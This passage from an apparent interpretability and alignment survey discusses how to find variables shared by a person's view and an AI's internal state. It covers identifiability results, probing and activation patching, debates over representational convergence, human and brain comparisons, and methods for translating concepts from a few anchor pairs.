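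Contrastive learning tends to discard information that does not help it match pairs. Kleinman and colleagues compared it with their autoencoder on pairs of images that showed the same handwritten digit at two random angles. They could recover the digit but not the angle from the contrastive encoding, whereas their autoencoder kept both. Losing this information does not matter to a researcher who only wants anchors, but one who also wants to know what the AI has detected and the person has not will need the private latents.

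### What the theorems promise

A variable is *identifiable* if the data and the method's assumptions determine it. For shared variables, the usual guarantee is block-identifiability, which *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) defines as recovering *h*(**z**), where **z** is the list of all the true shared variables and *h* is an unknown invertible function. The method loses no information, but it may mix the variables together. If the owner and the AI share an intruder's position and height, the method might return position plus height and position minus height, or some nonlinear combination of the two. *SmartCLIP* accepts this guarantee, arguing that a meaningful concept often takes up several dimensions anyway.

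A translator needs to identify individual variables within the block, because people ask about height, not about a mixture of variables. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against giving meanings to individual directions merely because an analysis has found the space that contains them. A few labelled examples may be enough to show which direction represents height. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove that comparing sufficiently diverse classes of observations can also separate individual concepts, though it doesn't name them. Where the diversity is limited, the comparison can still separate some of the concepts.

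Karakasis and Saad prove that if the true common factor is an exact natural latent over the views, any other exact natural latent is an invertible function of it, as in the earlier result about two natural latents. But CCA and contrastive learning reward agreement without requiring mediation, so they could find only a coarser variable, such as whether the temperature is above 50°C. The theorems that rule this out often assume that the researcher knows the number of shared dimensions. They also describe the best possible solution with unlimited data and, for contrastive learning, unlimited false pairs. Karakasis and Saad know of no proof that networks trained on finitely many samples converge to the common factor.

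With stronger assumptions, only a rotation remains unknown. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (Han, Matthes and Shen, 2026) assumes that each view takes weighted sums of the shared variables, adds independent private noise, and then distorts the result by an unknown smooth, invertible function. If the variables are Gaussian or belong to a few related families, nonlinear CCA undoes the distortion and recovers the space of variables that all the views share, whether there are two views or more.

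For networks with a limited number of outputs, the proof also requires the weakest shared correlation to be greater than the square of the strongest. This condition is easy to violate. If two Gaussian estimates of an intruder's position have a correlation of 0.9, their squares have a correlation of 0.81, and suitable cubic functions of them have a correlation of 0.73. In the earlier intruder example, the correlations were 0.9 for position, 0.6 for height and 0.3 for weight, so all three outputs of a three-output nonlinear CCA would be functions of position, and none would represent height or weight.

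Han and colleagues tested their result on artificial data with three views and five underlying variables. They measured the angle between the true space and the recovered one, where 0° is perfect and 90° means a direction is missing. The average was about 5° for CCA and almost the same for contrastive learning. On rendered images with eleven variables, both averaged about 8°. When they broke the condition on correlations, at least one direction stayed far from its target. They also prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, but the proof assumes fixed encoders, so it does not cover training the networks.

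A third view might help with anchors that are only facts about pixels. If the owner and the AI watch the same video, they share the glare on the lens as well as the state of the room. A guard inside the vault does not see the glare, so adding the guard's reports as a third view should remove the glare from the shared variables. But the tests seem to have used variables that all three views shared, and Han and colleagues leave cases where a view lacks some of the shared variables for future work. A third view can also remove good anchors. *DISCERN* (2026) gives a minimal case in which two views contain a quantity that the third lacks, and nobody can recover it from what all three share. If the guard has no thermometer, the temperature is no longer an anchor, even if the owner and the AI both know it.

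### Matching representations or matching concepts

Finding a shared space leaves open what a translation should preserve. Dhimoila, Boutin and colleagues (2026) distinguish two aims in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. *Translation* means converting one model's activations for an input into the other model's activations for the same input. *Concept consistency* means that both models' activations break down into the same concepts. The researchers obtain candidate concepts with sparse autoencoders, which describe each pattern of activations as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary.

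In theory, each aim implies the other if the sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations perfectly and no two combinations of concepts produce the same activations. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of several vision models and tested both aims by intervening on the learned concepts. They found that neither aim reliably implied the other in practice.

| Training objective, in addition to reconstruction | Translation score | Concept consistency score |
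|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| Translation, with matched pairs | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Concept consistency, with matched pairs | 0.055 | 0.602 |
| Both, with matched pairs | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Both, matching only overall distributions | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| Both, matching distributions plus 1 matched pair in 1,000 | 0.738 | 0.795 |

So a map that predicts a person's data well from an AI's activations may still fail to match their concepts. Unpaired data can't rule out swapped labels like those in the Latin example, because if the vault door is open half the time, exchanging "open" and "closed" leaves the overall frequencies the same. The finding that one pair in 1,000 was enough is encouraging, but these results compare models with other models. They also rely on proxy measures, because nobody knows the true concepts in real activations.

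### Why recoverability alone shows little

An anchor must be recoverable from the AI's internal state, but a probe can also recover variables that the AI itself doesn't compute. Suppose the owner and the AI receive the same video. If an early layer of the network preserves the details of the video, a strong enough probe can compute from it anything that a person could work out by watching. It can also compute things that no person would think of, such as whether the number of bright pixels is even. The redundancy error is then close to zero for every variable that the video determines, so the probe's success is no evidence that the AI has the concept.

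*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by fitting noise even when the activations don't contain the information, as in the example with 4,096 weights and 1,000 situations. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, a probe for parts of speech might rely on how common each word is.

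One remedy is to limit the probe, usually to a weighted sum of the activations. Layers of a network generally begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so the next layer could extract anything such a probe can. But the limited probe will miss a concept that the network stores in a more complicated form. It also helps to run the same probe on the raw video, because if it does equally well there, the network has not made the variable any easier to extract.

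Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. Each word gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears, and a probe learns to read the tags from a language model's activations. Since the tags are meaningless, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word goes with which tag. A useful probe does much better on the real task than on the control. In the vault, one could give each regular visitor a random tag. If a probe reads the tags almost as accurately as it reads whether a visitor is carrying a bag, its success with bags is weak evidence.

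*Usable information* replaces the choice between strong and weak probes with a measurement. For a family of probes, find the one that predicts the variable R best from the AI's state S, where *q*(R|S) is the probability it gives to the correct value. Then

usable information = H(R) − average of −log₂ *q*(R|S)

Suppose two activations record whether a lamp is on and whether its switch is up, and all four combinations are equally likely. Together, they provide 1 bit of information about whether the lamp and the switch agree. A probe limited to a weighted sum can extract none of that bit, because neither activation alone helps predict agreement, while a small neural network can extract all of it. The amount of usable information therefore depends on the family of probes, and a later layer can contain more of it than an earlier layer, even though it cannot contain more information in total. If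 a weighted sum can read from a later layer whether the lamp and the switch agree, the network itself has compared them.

No probe can have an average loss below H(R|S), so the loss also gives an upper bound on the redundancy error. Kleinman and colleagues applied usable information in this way to get the figures for their coloured scenes. Usable information still measures only what a probe can read from the activations, and the network may never use what the probe reads.

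### Changing the variable inside the network

One can test whether a network uses a variable by changing that variable inside the network and watching the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared this kind of test with probes on a vision network that counts objects. They trained a standard 12-layer network on simple images of one to ten black squares and rectangles until it counted perfectly on both training and test images. The network divides an image into patches, each with its own activations, and reads its final answer from an extra summary slot.

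For the intervention, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. They used 20 pairs of images, typically an image with two objects and the same image with one object removed. They copied the activations of a single image patch, or of the summary slot, from one run into the same place and layer in the other, and checked whether the answer changed. Separately, they trained linear probes to read the total count from a patch or the summary slot at each layer.

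The two methods often gave different results. In the final layers, probes read the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches no longer affected the answer. Probes also read the count from the summary slot with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the slot changed the answer only in the final layers. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from object patches, yet copying the patch of an object present in both images changed the answer from one to two.

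A patch contains more than one variable, so an effect on the answer does not show that the patch held the count. In another test, one image had three objects and the other had only one of them. Copying that object's patch from the three-object run into the one-object run raised the answer from one to two, but never to three, so the patch influenced the count without carrying the correct total. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers still pass information from the object patches to the summary slot, but the final layers no longer do. They call this account preliminary, and all their results come from one trained network and very simple images.

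Other studies find the same mismatch with more selective interventions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. A full probe succeeded at every layer, but shifting the activations along a single direction had its largest effect at layer 5. In another model, BAGEL, probes succeeded only in certain layers, and shifting the activations along one direction had no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a model's activations into features and found that many of the features a probe used had little influence on the model's true-or-false answers. A smaller set affected both the probe and the answers, and such features are better candidates for anchors.

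Interventions can mislead too. If the behaviour doesn't change, the network may have a second copy of the variable elsewhere, or may use the variable only for other tasks. If it does change, the intervention may have pushed the activations into a state that never occurs naturally, which can disrupt almost any behaviour. Shifting the activations by the same amount in a random direction gives a baseline for this disruption.

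An anchor doesn't strictly need to pass a causal test. A researcher who only wants to know how many objects are in an image could read the number from the final-layer patches, even if the network no longer uses those patches. But training is less likely to keep a variable accurate in new conditions if the network's behaviour doesn't depend on it. And someone who wants to state a goal for the AI in terms of an anchor needs a variable that affects what the AI does.

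### A checklist for a candidate anchor

A researcher who has found a candidate anchor R can check four things:

- **Redundancy error.** Train one probe to read R from the person's view and another to read it from the AI's state. Their average losses in new situations are upper bounds on the two redundancy errors. Compare them with the entropy of R, which is tiny for rare events such as the theft. Repeat the test with a control task, and with the AI's raw input in place of its state.
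- **Mediation error.** Group together situations in which R has the same value, and train contrastive encoders to match the two views within each group. If they do better than chance in new situations, the views share something that R leaves out, and their score gives a lower bound on how much. R can still be an anchor.
- **Held-out conditions.** Set aside whole conditions for testing, such as a different camera or season. Randomly chosen video frames are a poor test because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Include cases in which R comes apart from whatever usually accompanies it, such as a night when the room is empty but the camera shows old footage.
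- **Causal use.** Change R inside the network while disturbing as little else as possible. The AI's behaviour should change as it would if R had changed in the world, and a random shift of the same size should not have the same effect. Test several behaviours, because a network that uses the state of the door to predict the next video frame may ignore it when deciding whether to raise the alarm.

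## Do people and models encode the same variables?

We can find anchors only if people and AI systems encode some of the same variables. Most of the evidence comes from comparing whole representations, the patterns of activations that many inputs produce. Much of it compares models with other models, whose activations are easy to copy. Researchers then apply similar measures to people's judgements and brain recordings.

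### Three measures of similarity

Researchers usually compare two networks by showing both the same *n* items, such as photographs of objects, and checking how similarly they relate the items to one another. They can't compare the networks activation by activation, because the networks differ in size and the order of their units is arbitrary.

- **Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience. Let d_A(i,j) be the distance between the activations for items *i* and *j* in system A. The score is the correlation between d_A(i,j) and d_B(i,j) over all pairs of items.
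- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** starts by subtracting each system's average activations. K_A(i,j) is then the inner product of system A's activations for items *i* and *j*, which is large when the two patterns are strong and alike. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the sums cover all *i* and *j*:

 CKA = Σ K_A(i,j) K_B(i,j) / √[Σ K_A(i,j)² × Σ K_B(i,j)²]

- **Mutual nearest neighbours** uses only the identity of each item's *k* closest items, N_A(i) and N_B(i). The score is the average share that the two lists have in common:

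 (1/*nk*) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

These measures can give opposite results. Suppose a person's judgements place six objects along a line, with a cup at 0, a mug at 1, a hammer at 5, a saw at 6, a cat at 20 and a dog at 21. A model places the cup and mug at the same points but swaps the tools and the animals, so the cat and dog are at 5 and 6 and the hammer and saw are at 20 and 21. Every object has the same nearest neighbour in both systems, so mutual nearest neighbours with *k* = 1 gives a perfect score of 1. RSA gives −0.08 and CKA about 0.001, because the tools are closer than the animals to the crockery for the person, but farther from it for the model.

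### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that we see only shadows of a more fundamental world. On this view, photographs and their captions record the same events, so a model that learns from enough of either will end up with much the same representation.

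*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) gives several reasons to expect models to develop similar representations. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, so broader training leaves less room for models to differ. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and larger networks are more likely to find the ones that work. To test this, the researchers gave captions to language models and the matching images to vision models, and found that better language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models. The result depended on how similarity was measured. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that the original paper found only a very weak trend with centered kernel alignment (CKA), another similarity measure.

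### How size inflates the scores

Larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such effects, one from a network's width and one from its depth.

CKA is high even for unrelated representations when a layer's width (its number of activations) is large compared with the number of items. Two sets of random noise score about 0.5 if each has as many dimensions as there are items, and about 0.89 if each has eight times as many. Mutual nearest neighbours largely avoids this problem, because its expected score for unrelated representations is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width, where *k* is the number of neighbours and *n* the number of items. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, that is about 0.01.

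Depth matters because researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one means trying 768 pairs, and trying more pairs raises the best score expected by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each image with a random caption, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the best one. After repeating this many times, they take the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

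max[(*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

where *s* is the original score. A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score remains 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models come to agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. They say the CKA trend "largely disappears" after calibration, which is a fair description only if one gives little weight to the remaining correlation of 0.45.

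### Can the correction remove real agreement?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the correction itself may have removed the trend in CKA. They derive the average CKA after shuffling for a given pair of layers:

√(PR_A × PR_B)/(*n* − 1)

The participation ratio (PR) measures how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. It varies from layer to layer, so the chance level of CKA does too. The layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold for the best score, even if the best real score came from other layers.

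Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, which gives a calibrated score of 0.375. A larger model has a best score of 0.55, but one of its layers has a very high effective dimension, which raises the threshold to 0.35 and gives a calibrated score of 0.31. The larger model looks less similar, although its best layers may exceed their own chance level by more than the smaller model's do.

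Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Language models | Trend in best CKA before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When the paper instead compared fixed layers, halfway through each network or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families. The paper concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

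Their own results also show that these trends are fragile. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a trend to reach statistical significance. Huh's group had trimmed extreme activations before rescaling them. Without the trimming, the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the network reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual nearest neighbours, so even the trend that both sides accept can depend on a technical choice. All four families also date from around 2023, so they are weak evidence about the far more capable systems of 2026.

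Agreement can also be low even when the trend is rising. With 256 photographs, a typical vision model and language model shared about 9% of each item's ten nearest neighbours. With 16,384 photographs, they shared 0.85%. Koepke and colleagues had reported a similar collapse earlier in 2026, in *Back into Plato's Cave*, and inferred that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the test, because the ten nearest items in a larger collection are much closer, and choosing the same ones requires finer agreement. If the number of neighbours compared grows with the collection, the score stays roughly stable. The 0.85% is also about 14 times the chance level, whereas the 9% with 256 photographs is only about twice the chance level. The models therefore agree more than chance would predict, but they may still disagree about most fine comparisons.

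### Which relations converge

Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences. For a global measure that ignores distances, it uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. The paper also introduces a stricter version of each measure, in which a shared link counts for less if the two models give it different lengths.

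On the same 204 pairs of models, the calibrated tree score and the neighbour score rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.968. Requiring the lengths to match reduced both scores by similar amounts. Under a rule that gives a link 39% of its weight if the lengths differ by 10%, the neighbour score kept 39% of its value and the tree score kept 35%. Under a rule ten times as strict, each kept about 6%, and the tendency of larger models to agree more weakened. You et al. therefore argue that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

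The global half of this conclusion is doubtful. A minimum spanning tree always links every item to its nearest neighbour, so it contains a lot of local information. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared. In the six-object example, the person's tree and the model's tree share three of their five links: cup to mug, hammer to saw, and cat to dog. The other two links in each tree, which connect these pairs and contain all the global information, are completely different. In real models, links between such groups match more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they match better in larger models.

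Bangachev and colleagues suggest why neighbours might match when distances do not. In their account, each object has a few attributes out of a large set, and a model's activations are approximately a weighted sum of directions for those attributes, plus noise. Every good model has the attributes because they belong to the object, but the weights and directions vary between models. A cup and a mug share so many attributes that they are neighbours under almost any weights, but the distance from a cup to a cat depends on how much a model weights being alive compared with, say, size.

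To test this, the study used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into candidate attributes. These attributes often matched better across vision and language models than the original activations did. The study also found that text models agree more about common words than rare ones, as one would expect if part of the disagreement is estimation error from limited data. If this account is right, individual attributes are better places to look for anchors than the overall geometry.

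### Untrained networks also look alike

Shuffling removes agreement that would occur between unrelated representations, but two networks can have related representations without having learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 with one another, compared with 0.864 for untrained models with random weights. Untrained models also scored higher on mutual nearest neighbours, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for trained models, so width alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

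A network with random weights still preserves some of the structure of its input. Two questions with similar wording will usually produce similar activations, and networks with the same architecture will preserve much the same similarities. Training then gives each model its own way of processing the questions. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the agreement between language models comes from their shared architecture and that learning makes them less similar.

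This conclusion depends on which layers one compares. In layers before a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly, trained models had an average CKA of 0.875, about the same as untrained ones. In later layers, the trained models' average was 0.274. The finding also applies less easily to a vision model and a language model, because their different inputs give them much less similarity to begin with. Still, any claim that two trained models share a learned concept needs an untrained comparison as well as a shuffled one.

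Greater similarity between models doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. The models in Usama and Chang's study had more similar representations on questions that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, and Usama and Chang suggest this is because there are few correct ways to do a calculation, so the models that succeed have to work alike.

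### Comparisons with people's concepts of objects

All the evidence so far concerns models. To compare them with people, researchers need a human equivalent of activations, which odd-one-out choices can provide. In 2023, Martin Hebart and colleagues published the best-known collection of these, with 4.7 million choices about 1,854 everyday objects, as part of the THINGS project.

A statistical model turns these choices into dimensions. It gives each object *i* a list of scores *x*ᵢ, none of them negative, and sets the probability that a person will keep objects *i* and *j* together and reject *k* at

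exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) / [exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) + exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ⱼ·*x*ₖ)]

The fitting procedure favours solutions in which most scores are zero. Each dimension then applies to a limited set of objects and usually has a recognisable meaning, such as being an animal or being made of metal. The method is more useful for finding anchors than a single similarity score because it gives a list of candidate variables to compare individually.

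Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same task to a language model that worked from text and a multimodal model that worked from images. They collected 4.7 million choices about the same 1,854 objects and derived 66 dimensions for each model. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and the objects fell into clusters similar to those in people's judgements. The dimensions also matched patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

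However, these results come from the models' answers. A language model is trained on a lot of text about which objects people consider alike, so it could answer as people do without organising its own processing the same way. The information must be somewhere inside the model, since the answers depend on it, but it can serve as an anchor only once someone finds it there.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) worked from activations instead, in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They used the similarity of an image classifier's activations to pick the odd one out among images, then fitted dimensions to those choices as if a person had made them. Some dimensions concerned what an object is and others how it looks, but visual properties dominated in the network, while people relied more on meaning. Viewed alone, the network's dimensions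 seemed consistently interpretable, but a direct comparison with people revealed substantial differences. A label such as "animal" on a network's dimension is therefore weak evidence that the dimension tracks what people mean by "animal".

The results of these two studies may differ for at least two reasons. Du's models had learned from language, whereas Mahner's had learned to classify photographs. Du's group also measured the models' answers, while Mahner's measured their activations. A study could separate these explanations by giving odd-one-out questions to a modern multimodal model and examining its activations for the same objects.

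In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found that vision models do not capture all the levels at which people sort things, from breeds of dog up to living and non-living things. They trained one model to imitate human similarity judgements and used it to adjust others. The adjusted models agreed better with people on a range of similarity tasks and also performed better on several unrelated tasks. So the default overlap between a model's concepts and a person's is incomplete, but training can increase it. The findings also suggest that comparing nearest neighbours is a limited way to judge the overlap, since a model can put the cat next to the dog and still have no clear equivalent of "living thing".

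### Comparisons with the brain

Brain recordings don't require people to report anything. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies from 2023 to 2025 that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. In 22 of them, people read, listened or watched in a scanner, and a model processed the same material. The researchers then fitted weighted sums of the model's activations to predict the activity at each location in the brain. The correlation between the predicted and measured activity is the model's *brain score*.

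If people and models converge on the same representation, larger and better models should have higher brain scores, and several of the reviewed studies found that they do. Antonello and colleagues reported that the score rose with the logarithm of model size. But Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions. Further improvements in predicting text did not raise the score.

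Lin and colleagues found that the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed once they controlled for the number of dimensions, which casts doubt on the match. A larger model has more activations, so there are more weights to fit, and even an untrained model of the same size gains from this. Width affects CKA in much the same way. Other studies point to a genuine match. Merlin and Toneva, for example, still found some match in language areas after accounting for information about individual words and for how well the model predicted the next word.

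Training models on a wider range of tasks has also had mixed effects. Aw and colleagues compared 25 models and found that training to follow instructions raised the match between models and brains by an average of 6%, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit when they compared models of equal size. López-Cardona and colleagues interpret the evidence as a whole as support for the Platonic hypothesis. Given the control for dimensions, that interpretation overstates the evidence about model size, but there is still good evidence that models and brains have something in common.

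A brain score also gives little information about individual variables. A weighted sum of thousands of activations may predict a patch of cortex because both respond to the topic of a story, the length of its words or the speaker's tone. To find an anchor, researchers would have to show which of these variables the model and the brain share.

### Why would concepts converge?

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that the world itself determines most of the useful concepts and that many kinds of minds will arrive at them. His standard example is a gas at equilibrium. The gas's own chaotic motion makes a few numbers, such as its energy, a good summary of it, so those numbers should be as useful to an alien or a neural network as to a person. If everyday objects are like this, a model trained only on images and a model trained only on text should end up with concepts similar to each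 other's and to people's.

Critics accept that models converge but attribute this to the human origin of their training data. People photograph and write about what interests them, and cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, at speeds and resolutions that suit human perception. A vision model and a language model may therefore agree about cars because both learned from people who photograph and discuss cars, not from independent observations of the world. A model trained only on simulations of protein folding or the early universe might develop concepts with no counterpart in ordinary language.

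One reply is that such differences would disappear if a single model learned from all these sources together. Critics answer that people's instruments and interests would still have shaped every source. They also question the gas example, because temperature and energy are good summaries only for an observer who works at a certain scale and ignores individual molecules. In Wentworth and Lorell's theory, the natural latents of two pistons also depend on how the observer divides the gas.

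The experiments described above do not settle the matter, because nearly all the models learned from human photographs, recordings and text. For example, the finding that models agree more about common words could mean that more data brings models closer to the truth about the world, or closer to the habits of people who write. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue more generally that the evidence does not favor the claim that models converge on reality over the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. A better test would compare models trained on data from very different sources, such as radar or chemical sensors, collected in places where people had not chosen what to record.

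For current systems, this dispute may not matter much in practice, since both explanations predict some overlap with human concepts. It could matter more for a system that learns mainly from its own experiments. Such a system should keep the shared concepts if they come from the world, but if they come from human data, the overlap could shrink as the system relies less on that data.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimistic views on AI alignment, expects very capable systems to think in different concepts from ours. His 2022 list of reasons for pessimism described an AI's thoughts as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects natural abstraction, at least in the places that matter. Yudkowsky's comment on the post suggests that his view depends on the kind of concept. He would not be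 surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons help to predict the natural world. He expects less overlap for concepts about what one can do with things, and least for concepts that involve the thinker. For example, an AI might have nothing like "easy to understand", because easiness is not a feature of the environment and the AI may have no equivalent of effort.

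If Yudkowsky is right, the vault door is a much better candidate for an anchor than whether the vault is "secure" or whether an explanation is "clear". The studies of people cannot test this prediction well because they mostly use photographs of objects and passages of text. An odd-one-out task with actions, plans or explanations instead of objects would test it more directly.

Some also argue that language models must be able to translate their concepts into English, whatever those concepts are. A model turns its internal state into English billions of times during training, so training should favour internal concepts that are easy to express in English, or at least a reliable conversion. The usual objection is that training checks the conversion only against text that people wrote, so a model with very different concepts could pass every check and still apply words like "approve" strangely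 in situations that no person has described.

### Why a high score does not give an anchor

A similarity score averages over everything in a representation, so it can be high even when the one variable that matters is missing. Suppose the owner's model of the vault has 100 independent features with equal variance, and the AI's model is the same except that random noise replaces the feature "the diamond is there". With enough recorded scenes, their CKA similarity score is 0.99.

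A perfect anchor can also exist when the CKA score is low. Suppose the owner's view contains one feature, whether the door is open, while the AI's state contains that feature and 99 unrelated features that vary just as much. The CKA between the view and the state is only 0.1, although anyone could read whether the door is open from either one without error. A low score may just mean that the AI's state contains many features that the person's view lacks, so a researcher can't use a CKA threshold to decide whether to look for anchors.

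CKA and RSA scores also don't provide a map between the two systems. Rotating all of a model's activations together leaves both scores unchanged, so even a score of 1 would not show which direction represents the door.

Even a known match doesn't settle what the matched state is about. Landau and Keren compare this to a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about the mind. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog. It also occurs whenever dog-shaped light reaches the eye, and sometimes when someone sees a horse in poor light. Correlation alone can't determine whether the state means "dog", "dog-shaped light" or "dog or badly lit horse". Likewise, all three measures give the same score whether the AI represents the diamond or only the video of it, unless the recorded scenes include a night when a thief plays old footage.

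Landau and Keren favour theories on which a state's content depends on its function, including what the rest of the system does with it. Changing a state inside a network gives evidence about its function, but a similarity score does not. Usama and Chang found that a probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct could do the same for other models with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. But removing the relevant directions from a model's activations changed only 1.5% of its answers, or 5.5% in a larger test, so the models barely used the little information they shared about whether they were right.

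## How do a few anchors carry over to other concepts?

Once a researcher has some anchors, they still need to translate the concepts that have no known partner. Methods for doing this treat each concept as a point in a space, such as a pattern of activations in a network or a position on a map of people's similarity judgements. An *anchor pair* is two points in different spaces that stand for the same thing. A researcher can get such pairs from an anchor variable such as the state of the vault door, by matching the AI's average activations when the door is open to the owner's concept of an open door.

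### Describing a concept by its similarities to anchors

A hiker can describe a place to someone with a different map by giving its distance from a few landmarks. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, do something similar for neural networks. They replace a point *x* with the list of its similarities to *k* anchors:

r(*x*) = (sim(*x*, *a*₁), …, sim(*x*, *a*ₖ))

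The method uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two points in the same direction from the origin, 0 for points at right angles and −1 for points in opposite directions. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling a whole space leaves these values unchanged. Two networks whose spaces differ only in those ways will therefore give a concept the same list of similarities to the anchors. Shifting a space does change the values, so the method works best when the average of each space lies at the origin.

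Suppose a person's map has two dimensions and three anchors: a cup in the direction 0°, a hammer at 90° and a cat at 200°. The map also has a spoon at 30°, but we don't know which of the AI's concepts matches it. In the AI's space, the cup, hammer and cat are at 110°, 200° and 310°, and two unlabelled concepts are at 140° and 80°.

| Concept | Similarity to cup | To hammer | To cat |
|---|---|---|---|
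| Person's spoon (30°) | 0.87 | 0.50 | −0.98 |
| AI's concept at 140° | 0.87 | 0.50 | −0.98 |
| AI's concept at 80° | 0.87 | −0.50 | −0.64 |

The concept at 140° is the spoon. The cup alone can't show this, because both candidates are 30° from the cup. Their angles from the hammer distinguish them, and the angle from the cat provides a check.

Moschella and colleagues tried this on two models of English words, FastText and Word2Vec, which had been trained on different texts. They used 300 randomly chosen words as anchors and compared the lists for about 20,000 words that both models knew. The average similarity between a word's two representations rose from 0.01 to 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other model was usually the same word. The match was weaker for each word's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, where the shared words made up only 34% to 39% of all the words in either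 set.

### Fitting a map to anchor pairs

Relative representations assume the two spaces have the same angles. A researcher who doubts this can instead fit a linear map, a matrix *W* chosen so that *Wa*ᵢ is as close as possible to *b*ᵢ, the partner of anchor *a*ᵢ.

In *d* dimensions, a general linear map *W* has *d*² entries and each anchor pair gives *d* equations, so determining *W* requires at least *d* pairs. The anchors must also be independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. With fewer than *d* independent anchors, some direction *u* is at right angles to all of them. We can then change what *W* does to *u* without affecting the fit at any anchor, but this changes the translation of every concept with a component along *u*. Many text models represent a passage by 768 numbers, so a map between two such models needs 768 independent pairs, or 769 if it can also add a constant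 shift.

An orthogonal map allows only rotations and reflections. The best one is *W* = *UV*ᵀ, where *USV*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Σ *b*ᵢ*a*ᵢᵀ. An orthogonal map has about half as many free numbers as a general one, but this reduces the number of anchors needed by at most one. With *d* − 1 independent anchors, one still can't tell the right map from its mirror image, which is why the cup alone was not enough. An orthogonal map helps more when the anchors are noisy, because it cannot stretch some directions to fit the errors.

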